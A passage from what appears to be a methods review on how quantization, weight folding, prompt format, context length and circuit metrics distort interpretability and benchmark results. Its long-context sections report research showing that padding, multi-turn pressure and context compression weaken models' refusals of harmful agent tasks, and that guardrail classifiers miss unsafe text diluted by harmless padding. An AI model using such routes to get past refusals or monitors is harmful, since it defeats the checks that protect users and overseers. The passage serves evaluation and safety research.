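| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

Most of the features that failed to survive at 6 bits were degraded rather than damaged. In Gemma, 48.7% of all features were degraded and none were damaged. Survival rates also depend on the chosen cutoff of 0.9. For Pythia at 6 bits, a cutoff of 0.8 would raise survival from 62% to 80%, and a cutoff of 0.95 would lower survival to 44%. Features with strong peak activations survived much more often. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter.

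Perplexity can miss this damage because it depends only on the probability the model gives to the actual next token. An activation can change without affecting the output of later layers, or in ways that raise this probability for some tokens and lower it for others. In Duan's most striking example, Gemma's perplexity improved at 7 bits even though 18.7% of features were degraded.

However, the improvement may be an artifact of the test. The unquantized Gemma had a perplexity of 459 when Duan split the text into short blocks and 46 with longer, overlapping windows. Both are far higher than what Owen and colleagues measured for this model with a BOS token, so Duan's text may have lacked one. At 6 bits, perplexity was 4.0% worse with blocks but 3.5% better with windows. The 7-bit result for Pythia is smaller but easier to trust. Perplexity was only 2.3% worse, and 13.7% of features no longer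 survived.

Duan used round-to-nearest, so features may survive better under GPTQ or AWQ. A low correlation may also mean that the model still represents the concept, but in a direction the old SAE doesn't capture. Some findings seem to carry over to quantized models. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites work by Chhabra and Khalili in which the refusal direction survived 8-bit and AWQ quantization.

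Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, studied individual neurons instead of SAE features. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to a prediction, and called a neuron salient if its score exceeded 80% of the highest score in its layer. The table gives the number of neurons in the first, middle and last layers that were salient for at least one of a set of yes-or-no questions.

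| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

At 4 bits, the number of salient neurons rose in the first three models and fell in the other two. Singh and Sajjad suggest that quantization makes small models spread their predictions over more neurons and larger ones over fewer, with Llama 2 7B as an exception. Five models are too few to establish this pattern. In Mistral, nearly all of the drop occurred in the first layer, where the number fell from 513 to 142, while the middle layer hardly changed.

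Singh and Sajjad conclude overall that quantization caused no drastic change. The number of dead neurons, which stay near zero on every input, was almost constant, and accuracy usually fell by only 1 to 4 points, although 8-bit Phi-2 lost 17 points on one task. Duan's more worrying results do not contradict this, because Singh and Sajjad counted neurons, and a count can stay the same even when the neurons being counted change. Duan followed each feature separately, which is the relevant test for someone who wants to use a particular feature in a quantized model.

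### Weight processing

Interpretability software sometimes rewrites a model's weights so that its outputs stay the same but its activations are easier to interpret. The most common example involves normalization. Before each attention or feed-forward step, many models subtract the average from a token's vector and divide by its standard deviation. They then multiply each entry by a learned gain *g* and add a learned bias *b*, and the next step multiplies the result by a weight matrix *W* and adds another bias *c*. If *x* is the normalized vector, the software can *fold* the gain and the first bias into the next step:

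(*x* ⊙ *g* + *b*)*W* + *c* = *x*(diag(*g*)*W*) + (*bW* + *c*)

Here ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and diag(*g*) is the diagonal matrix of gains. Suppose an entry of *x* is 3, its gain is 2, the relevant weight is 5 and the biases are zero. The original model turns 3 into 6 and then into 30. After folding, the gain is 1 and the weight is 10, so the result is still 30, but an analyst who reads the activation between the two steps finds 3 instead of 6.

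TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* documents several other changes of this kind:

- **Centering the weights that write to a token's vector** removes the average from whatever each layer adds. The outputs stay the same because normalization would subtract the average anyway. In models with RMSNorm, which skips that subtraction, the analyst should leave centering off.
- **Centering the final weight matrix** subtracts a constant from the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2, which give exactly the same probabilities.
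- **Folding value biases** moves a constant out of each attention head into the layer's overall bias. This works because a head's attention weights always sum to one.

The last change can affect an ablation even though it doesn't change the intact model's outputs. In the original model, setting a head's output to zero also removes the constant part of that output. After folding, the constant is in the layer's bias, so the same ablation leaves it in place. Replacing the head's output with its average avoids this discrepancy, because the average includes the constant whenever the head's output does.

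TransformerLens used to apply folding and centering by default. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new loading interface that keeps the original weights unless the analyst asks for processing, which the library's migration guide describes as the "biggest behavioral change". A researcher who moves an old script to the new interface and changes only the loading command will get different activations from the same model. An SAE trained on processed activations may then receive inputs in a form that was absent from its training data.

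Neither default suits every analysis. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends processed weights for direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component adds to a token's logit, and warns that the original weights give wrong attributions. It recommends the original weights when outputs must match those of the model's standard implementation.

Processed weights give exactly the same outputs as the originals only in exact arithmetic, because rewriting the weights changes the rounding errors. This matters most in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that a tiny error can grow much larger by changing which subnetwork the model selects, and suggests skipping weight processing for these models. There is rarely a reason to process the weights when studying behavior. Processing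 is part of the specification in a study of activations, so another researcher needs the library version and settings to reproduce the result.

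## Prompt formatting

Precision and weight processing are software settings that few readers ever see. The prompt format is plain text, but research papers rarely discuss it either. Here is one question in two formats:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
Answer:
```

```
QUESTION - Which planet is closest to the Sun? || (1) Venus || (2) Mercury || (3) Mars || ANSWER -
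```

The same question and options can be formatted with different letter case, separators (a colon or a dash), spacing (line breaks or double bars) and option labels. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses five templates that differ only in such details, for example "Answers" or "ANSWERS" and "A." or "A)". An analyst can also reword the instruction and, with a chat model, has to decide whether to apply the chat template. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), wrapping one prompt in the chat template lowered accuracy.

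Larger changes are harder to call equivalent. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) includes a variant that adds three solved examples and another that tells the model to think step by step. Both are reasonable prompts, but they give the model more information or more room to reason. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, the choice between these and a plain question is Type N, while the choice between a colon and a dash is a clear case of Type E.

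### Searching for the best and worst format

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a method for searching the space of prompt formats. It starts from a grammar that builds each field of a prompt from a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Further rules join the fields and label the options. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, though the letter case of the descriptors can differ. The *spread* is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

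Running 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers. FormatSpread avoids most of these with Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy. In each round, the program draws a random value from every distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions. Suppose format A has 15 correct answers out of 20 and format B has 12. If every accuracy was equally likely at the start, the distributions are now Beta(16, 6) and Beta(13, 9), and B's draw will beat A's about one time in six. The program therefore keeps testing B occasionally but soon stops testing a format with 3 out of 20. Halfway through the budget, it switches to searching for the worst format. With 51,200 answers, the result was within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the same budget was divided equally among the formats.

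Sclar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and several Llama 2 and Falcon models on 53 classification tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy across formats was 7.5 points and the largest was 76, for Llama 2 13B. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. On one task, sorting passages into four types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would get about a quarter right, so the colons probably pushed the model toward particular wrong labels.

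Changing the prompt format also changed model rankings. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, the trailing model led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant.

The effects of small formatting changes were also hard to predict. Sclar and colleagues changed a prompt's format twice, one detail at a time, and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. It did so in about a third of cases, which is what we would expect if the three formats' accuracies were in random order. An analyst therefore can't find the highest and lowest accuracies by adjusting one detail at a time.

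The format also affects the model's internal activations. A classifier using Llama 2 7B's last-layer activations could identify a prompt's format, out of ten, with at least 98% accuracy on every task examined. If an analyst formats harmful and harmless requests differently, a probe could learn to detect the format instead of the harm.

### Varying several choices at once

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) tested 6 sets of option labels, 7 separators between options, 6 orderings of the options, and 13 wordings of the instruction, each with and without five solved examples first. Combining these choices gives 6,552 versions of each question. The study used 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and collected more than 250 million answers from five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

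Mistral 7B's accuracy differed by 8 points between instruction wordings, even when averaged over all the other formatting choices. Model rankings also changed with the format, partly because the models did best with different options. Greek-letter labels gave OLMoE its highest average accuracy but were third best for Mistral. The original prompt, which is the usual choice, gave Mistral unusually high scores, more than one standard deviation above its average in 35 of 57 MMLU subjects. Adding solved examples narrowed the range of scores, but the range often stayed above 20 points.

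The most extreme result is OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, which ranged from 1% to 99%. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the right ending for a short text. The order of the options may explain much of this range, because some of the orders put the correct answer in a fixed place, such as first. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% if the correct answer always came first and 0% if it always came last. Such orders are useful for testing position bias, but they are not a reasonable choice for measuring what a model knows.

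Small samples also widen the range. Each accuracy in DOVE comes from 100 questions. If format had no systematic effect and each version independently gave the model a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error would be 5 points, and the best and worst of 6,552 versions would typically be about 38 points apart. That is far less than 98, but it is a reason not to attribute a range of 20 or 30 points entirely to formatting.

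### Changing the words of the question

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, changed the wording of the questions but kept the layout the same. They used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite three benchmarks in two ways, by substituting synonyms and by rearranging the grammar, for example from active to passive. They ran 23 models, from 0.3 to 235 billion weights, on the original and rewritten versions. In SQuAD, the model has to find an answer in a passage. AMEGA consists of open-ended clinical questions and is scored out of 50.

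| Benchmark | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, grammar | Ranking agreement, synonyms | Ranking agreement, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap, F1) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Kendall's τ measures ranking agreement as the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so 0.98 means two or three pairs swapped, and 0.87 means about 16 did. More than 90% of pairs kept their order in every test, and on MMLU the ranking barely changed even though scores fell sharply. Kostić and colleagues nevertheless call the rankings brittle, and some individual models did move. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD with synonyms.

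Some of that drop probably occurred because the synonyms made the questions worse. In one MMLU item, the correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Abraham Maslow's theory that some motives matter more for survival than others. The synonym version changes this to "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew the theory hesitate. Synonyms lowered performance less on SQuAD, where the rewriting had to leave the answer intact, although the task is also different.

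Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU (the drop had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of model size). This doesn't necessarily mean they are more fragile, because a small model's score has little room to fall if it starts near the level of guessing. Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, started at 25.7% and lost 0.9 points.

### How much comes from the scoring

All of these studies needed a rule for turning the model's output into a score. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact*, argue that rigid rules create much of the apparent sensitivity. One of their templates tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts with "I", but likelihood scoring compares only how probable each option is as the continuation. That comparison may have little to do with the answer the model would give. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model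 Comparisons* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which chat models' most probable option letter often differed from their written answer. Matching rules can also misscore open-ended answers. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", a word-overlap score gives only half credit. Different templates lead to different phrasings, so the scoring errors vary with the template and look like changes in the model's ability.

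To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored the answers with the usual rules and again with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with the rules and 0.5 with the judge. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from about 0.31 with the rules to 0.92 with the judge. With only four models, swapping two adjacent ones in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means that most pairs of templates ranked the models in the same order.

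The explanation also holds for older models. With a language-model judge, the standard deviation for the chat version of Llama 2 7B fell from 14.1 points to 1.8. A scoring rule can also work as well as a judge. On MATH, where the usual rule already recognizes equivalent expressions, rankings were equally stable under both. Human markers also agreed closely with the judge on a sample of 3,600 answers. This is strong evidence against reading FormatSpread's results as a measure of what models know, since Sclar and colleagues scored answers by likelihood or exact match.

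The case is weaker outside the main example. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, across all seven models on MATH and the four open models on the other benchmarks. The last column gives the share of 50 questions on which human markers reached the same verdict for all 12 templates. They marked answers from only one model per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual rule | Rank correlation, judge | Same verdict for all templates |
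|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

Even with the judge, the rank correlation on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, was only 0.50. The template changed whether the model's answer was right on almost half of the questions, and random token sampling can't be the reason because decoding was greedy. Many of these changes cancel out in an average. Kostić and colleagues' results on AMEGA also suggest that a judge doesn't remove every effect, because a language model scored those answers too.

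Hua and colleagues also tried a second judge model on ARC-Challenge and got nearly the same results, but they did not vary the wording of the judge's prompt. Their judge had the easy task of comparing a reply with a known answer. The prompt can matter more when a judge must choose the better of two replies. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), judges favored the same reply under two equivalent prompts on only 7 or 8 of 10 questions, depending on the judge.

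Whether to count a correct answer in the wrong format also depends on what the score should measure. A test of knowledge should count it, since it is evidence of knowledge. But a developer building software that expects a single letter has reason to count it as a failure, because the software will fail when it receives a sentence.

### Consistency in the strongest models

The models in these studies are now well behind the best ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting mugs in a picture or editing a string of letters. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the visual layout.

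Every model answered each prompt six times. The ordinary score is the share of correct answers. The strict score is the probability that four runs of each of the four prompts, 16 runs in all, would be correct. If *c* of the six runs on a prompt were correct, the probability for that prompt is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The family's score is the product over its four prompts. Five correct runs out of six give 5/15, so one wrong answer in 24 runs cuts the family's score from 1 to 1/3.

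| Model | Single try | All 16 runs correct | All 16, if prompts failed independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 77.4% |

These five models score 96% to 98% on a single try and average 86% on the strict test. The last column takes each model's chance of getting one prompt right four times and raises it to the fourth power. The actual scores are only 2 to 3 points higher, so failing one prompt does little to predict whether a model will fail the others in its family. Most of the roughly 10-point drop comes from small error rates compounding over 16 runs, rather than from changes in wording.

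Some failures do depend on the prompt variant. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall came from variants that a model got wrong all six times, and among the top 12 models, in most failing families the trouble was with just one variant. But different models often failed the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, which suggests that it was harder. Variants in a family can also have different answers, so a family is closer to four similar questions than to one question in four formats.

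The scores probably overstate how often these models fail on everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. Images were also a bigger problem than text. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers, and the top nine models had strict scores of 83% to 97% on text-only families.

### One format, many formats or a range

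The simplest response to format sensitivity is for everyone to use the same format. OLMES, a 2024 standard discussed by Habba and colleagues, specifies formatting and other details of evaluation. A standard makes results reproducible and removes the temptation to choose a flattering format. However, it can disadvantage a model that does badly with the chosen options. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the best template was the same across models on only about 30% of datasets, so no standard is likely to suit every model.

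Giving each model its own best format seems fairer, but that format is hard to find. Du, Liang and colleagues compared 20 prompts on random samples of questions in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026). For Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU, the rankings from five samples of 200 questions had an average correlation of 0.86, yet four different prompts came first across the five samples. Several prompts were nearly tied, so chance decided the winner. The winner's score is also too high on average because luck helped it win, so a fair estimate needs new questions.

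Averaging scores over many formats avoids having to pick one. According to *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Mizrahi and colleagues call for evaluation with several prompts, and Maia Polo and colleagues offer a method that estimates the scores of many templates from a small number of answers. Averaging need not require more requests. In the earlier example, formats had a standard deviation of 4 points and 1,000 requests had a sampling error of 0.95. Dividing the same 1,000 requests among 16 randomly drawn formats would reduce the total standard deviation from 4.11 points to √(4²/16 + 0.95²), or 1.38. The average still depends on which formats are in the pool, and it can hide a format in which the model fails badly.

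Reporting the spread of scores makes such failures visible. Sclar and colleagues recommend giving the range across plausible formats. The range tends to grow with the number of formats, so readers need to know how many the analyst tried. A standard deviation doesn't have this tendency. In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) report the standard deviation beside the average for 13 models under a set of ordinary system prompts (general instructions that come before the user's request). Seed 1.6 Flash averaged 70.8% with a standard deviation of 0.63 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 67.3% with a standard deviation of 2.63 points. These figures combine three benchmarks, which hides some of the variation. On MMLU-Pro alone, Flash-Lite's standard deviation was 11.07 points.

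How to handle variation across prompt formats depends on the claim. Sclar and colleagues accept a single format for a system that will always use it, and the evaluation should then use that format. A fixed format also suits a developer tracking successive versions of one model. An average across formats describes typical use if those formats resemble what users write. For a claim that a model refuses dangerous requests however people phrase them, the result on the worst format matters most, and an average could be badly misleading.

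To compare two models, the analyst should run both in the same formats and report the difference in each, because separate score ranges can hide a consistent lead. Suppose model A scores 3 points higher than model B in every format, while each model's score varies by 10 points across formats. The ranges overlap, but A leads in every format. If A instead leads in 90% of formats and B in the rest, the flip rate, or the chance that two formats drawn independently at random rank the models differently, is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

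## Sequence length

Changing a prompt's format usually changes its length. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) wrote the same facts in four formats, and the table version took 37% more tokens than plain text. Researchers also choose how much text surrounds the question, how long the model's answer may be, and how much of the answer to score. A paper that reports "a limit of 512 tokens" could mean any of these three, and each can distort a result differently.

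### Adding text around a harmful request

Safety tests mostly use short prompts, but an agent that has worked on a task for hours may have 100,000 tokens of earlier text in its context. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested whether that much text changes what models refuse. The researchers used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a model carries out harmful and benign tasks with simulated tools. One harmful task is to generate a fake video of two politicians and post it as real. They chose the easiest version of the tasks, with step-by-step instructions, so that any failure would come from the added text rather than the task.

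They then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before the task, like an earlier conversation, or after it, like material a user adds later. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks the model was supposed to ignore. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task. A model's context window is the most text it accepts.

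| Model | Context window | Success on benign tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | fell from 80% to 40% | rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | fell to zero | fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | fell by 10 points | dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further | stayed very high |

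Hadeliya and colleagues are inconsistent about how far Grok's refusal rate fell. They give a rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding in the abstract, but say in the results section that the rate halved.

Padding made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more often and Grok less often, but both models became worse at harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on them fell to about a third. Grok's scores on both harmful and benign tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals, so these may not reflect caution. A refusal rate at long context is therefore hard to interpret without the scores on both kinds of task.

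The type and position of the padding also affected performance. GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by Wikipedia articles, random tokens and other tasks. The performance of both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok declined more slowly when the padding came before the task, perhaps because the instructions were then closer to the point where the model had to act on them.

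These options are not interchangeable. A list of other tasks, of any length, can confuse a model about what to do, and a prompt of 100,000 random tokens is unrealistic. Real agents mostly accumulate code and tool output, which Hadeliya and colleagues did not test. They also accessed the models through different providers, whose safety filters may account for some of the differences they found.

### Newer models and real conversations

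Eliav tested newer models on questions about a program-generated reference work rather than on harmful requests. The work describes 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so the models could not know the answers from training. Eliav gave them between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it, and some of the questions contained a false premise. The table shows how often each model declined to answer the false-premise questions instead of correcting the premise or agreeing with it.

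| Model | 2K | 16K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

All five models more often declined to answer as the text approached their maximum context length. These questions are harmless, so safety training is an unlikely explanation. If the same thing happens with harmful requests, a judge that counts every non-answer as a refusal will make models look safer at long context than they are.

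The effect of format also depended on length. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model recalled at least 98% of the facts in every format. At 128,000, Haiku recalled 38% from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other three formats. Sonnet at 512,000 tokens, however, did best with plain text, recalling 87% against 67% from Markdown.

Comparing lengths also requires asking the same questions at each one. Eliav's main questions came from a different part of the reference work at each length, and Gemini's recall from Markdown seemed to improve from 90% at 256,000 tokens to 100% at 512,000. Recall did not improve on a fixed set of 20 questions repeated at every length, so the apparent gain came from easier questions at 512,000 tokens.

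Padding isolates the effect of length, but it is artificial. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) instead uses a simulated user who keeps pressing for harmful help. The share of safe responses fell from nearly 100% in the opening turns to about 45% by turn 11, and one model, Gemma 4 26B, reached 15%. The decline can't be attributed to length alone, because the user also keeps trying new arguments. Some evidence suggests that earlier text matters, however. In very long conversations with gpt-oss-20b, the user's messages became less harmful after 30 to 40 turns, but the model's answers did not become safer again.

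Shortening the context can also change a model's behavior. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), compressing the input with an encoder cut a Mistral model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 62.8% to 10.9%.

### Where the answer stops

Suppose a model asked for a dangerous recipe writes 250 tokens of history and warnings, then gives the full recipe. With a limit of 200 tokens, the judge receives only the history and warnings and marks the answer harmless. The judge makes the opposite error when the limit cuts off a late refusal, as in the earlier example of the analyst who raised a 200-token limit. Raising the limit can move the measured rate of harmful answers in either direction and reverse the ranking of two models.

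A limit on output length can also turn correct answers into failures. Suppose a reasoning model would solve 80 of 100 mathematics problems without the limit, but 30 of its correct solutions exceed the limit before they reach the answer. It scores 50%. A model that writes shorter solutions and solves 70 problems, all within the limit, scores 70% and appears to be better at mathematics.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a critique of safety evaluations, that researchers have no consistent standard for answer length, although earlier work had found that it affects how often attacks succeed. Some studies fix the number of tokens the model generates, and others fix the number the judge reads. The same number of tokens can cover different amounts of text, because tokenizers differ. A model whose tokenizer splits text into short pieces will have written less after 500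 tokens than one whose tokenizer uses long pieces. Counting in the judge's tokens gives every model about the same amount of text.

Beyer and colleagues recommend letting the model finish and judging the whole response, up to its end-of-turn token, because this is closest to what a user would receive. That seems the right default for most safety claims, though a shorter limit makes sense if the product being tested has the same limit. Some answers never end because the model gets stuck repeating itself, so the analyst still needs to set a maximum length. It should be high, and the paper should report how many answers reached it.

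A multiverse analysis can include several generation limits with little extra compute. A limit normally stops generation without changing the earlier tokens, so an analyst who saves the complete answers can cut them at 100, 200 or 500 tokens and score each version without running the model again. This doesn't work if the prompt mentions the limit or if a setting changes how much the model reasons, since either can change the answer from the start.

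### How much of the answer to score

Even when a response contains a complete answer, the evaluator has to decide which part to score. Eliav ran a separate test in which models wrote essays under up to 160 rules, and an automatic check flagged 72 responses that contained leaked planning notes or repeated text. Of these, 43, all from the Qwen models, contained a complete essay that followed the rules. Eliav extracted and scored those essays and counted the other 29 responses as failures. Scoring all 72 responses in full would have been stricter. As with correct answers in the wrong format, the right rule depends on what the score should measure.

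For agents, the choice concerns actions as well as text. Hadeliya and colleagues recorded some refusals that came only after the model had used at least one tool. A scorer will count such a run as a refusal if they look at the last message, but may count it as compliance if they look at the first action. Neither label reflects the partial harm done when a model gathers information for a fraud and then declines to send the emails. Hadeliya and colleagues gave partial credit for completed steps even when a run ended in a refusal. Longer padding made late refusals a larger share of the total, especially for Grok, so the choice matters more at long context.

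Giving the scorer more text can also make it miss unsafe content. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that guardrails, which are classifiers that flag unsafe text, detected 76% of unsafe samples at about 250 tokens but only 25% when harmless text brought the total to 32,000. When the added text repeated the unsafe text instead, detection fell only from about 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution by harmless text rather than from length itself. A judge that reads a long agent transcript may have the same weakness. Scoring the transcript in sections would reduce dilution but could miss harm that is only apparent from several steps together.

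### Error by position in sparse autoencoders

Text length also affects how well an SAE appears to work. Lieberum and colleagues measured the reconstruction error of Gemma Scope's SAEs at each position in texts of 1,024 tokens, leaving out special tokens such as BOS. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error was close to zero at the start and rose steeply over the first few tokens. What happened next depended on what the SAE reconstructed:

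- **Attention output:** the error kept rising, but was almost flat after 100 tokens.
- **Feed-forward output:** the error peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly.
- **The token's full vector after the layer:** the error kept rising and leveled off more gradually.

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention is most useful for tracking connections across a long text, so it does more as the text gets longer. Much of what feed-forward steps do, such as recognizing short sequences of words, needs little context. Lieberum and colleagues also put the reconstructions back into the model and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Predictions seemed to worsen slightly less at the first few positions, but those measurements were too noisy to show much.

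Suppose an SAE has an error of 0.1 on each of the first 20 tokens of a text and 0.2 on every later one. Its average error is 0.169 on texts of 64 tokens, 0.184 on texts of 128 and 0.198 on texts of 1,024. The same SAE has a 15% lower error on the shortest texts than on the longest, so scores from texts of different lengths are not comparable.

### What short contexts leave out

In one of the best-known SAE studies, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. They used 40 billion tokens of text in contexts of only 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. Half the tokens in such a context have fewer than 32 tokens before them. They acknowledge that 64 tokens may be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviors to appear.

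Karvonen and colleagues trained the SAEs for SAEBench on contexts of 1,024 tokens, but several of the benchmark's tests use only 128, including those that measure reconstruction, how well a language model can describe each feature, and whether a few features are enough to identify a concept. With so little text, the starting point also matters. For code, the concept test skips the first 150 characters, about 50 tokens, because many files open with a license notice.

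*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) still uses contexts of 1,024 tokens and cuts its documents to that length. Beyer and colleagues assume a default of 500 tokens for one answer when they estimate the cost of an attack. That answer alone is nearly eight times as long as Gao's context, before counting the user's request or any earlier turns.

Short contexts are probably adequate for features that depend on nearby text, such as those for a word, a phrase or a language. They are poorly suited to finding a feature that means "the user is rephrasing a request the model refused ten turns ago". That situation cannot occur within 64 tokens, so an SAE trained on texts of that length has no examples from which to learn the feature. Failing to find it would therefore be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

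Gemma Scope's error curves flatten, which is mildly reassuring because an SAE that works at position 200 should work about as well at position 1,000. However, a rarely active feature contributes little to average error, so an SAE could miss it and still have a low average error. The curves also stop at 1,024 tokens, far short of the 100,000 at which Hadeliya and colleagues saw agents break down.

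More realistic training text helps with part of the problem. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 on the models' own replies to prompts from public chat datasets, whereas their predecessors had wrapped ordinary documents in chat markers. But a collection of real chats can still be mostly short ones, so length needs to be tested separately.

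One direct test would be to run a passage through the model alone and again after 10,000 tokens of earlier conversation, then compare each feature's activations on the passage token by token, as Duan did for quantized models. Some activations *should* change, because earlier text can alter what a passage means. Using both related and unrelated conversations would help separate those changes from the effect of length. If a feature labeled "weapons" stopped responding to the same sentence after an unrelated conversation, its short-context label would not be a safe basis for monitoring long contexts.

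## Circuits: the same behavior, different explanations

A circuit describes how a model gets from its input to its output. Researchers have to make many more choices to find a circuit than to find an SAE feature, which describes something the model represents. The most studied circuit is for indirect object identification (IOI), the task mentioned earlier of finishing a sentence about John and Mary with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues found it in 2022 in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer.

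They tested the circuit by leaving it intact and ablating the rest of the model. If the circuit does the work, the model should still prefer "Mary" to "John". For each sentence, let *d* be the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is

faithfulness = 100% × (average *d* with only the circuit intact) / (average *d* in the full model)

If ablation reduced the average *d* from 4 to 3.48, for example, faithfulness would be 87%, which is the score Wang's team reported.

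### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Wang's team had ablated whole attention heads, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three different names (mean ablation). An analyst can also replace it with the output from a single other sentence (resample ablation), or cut individual edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another.

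| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean over more sentences | Higher |
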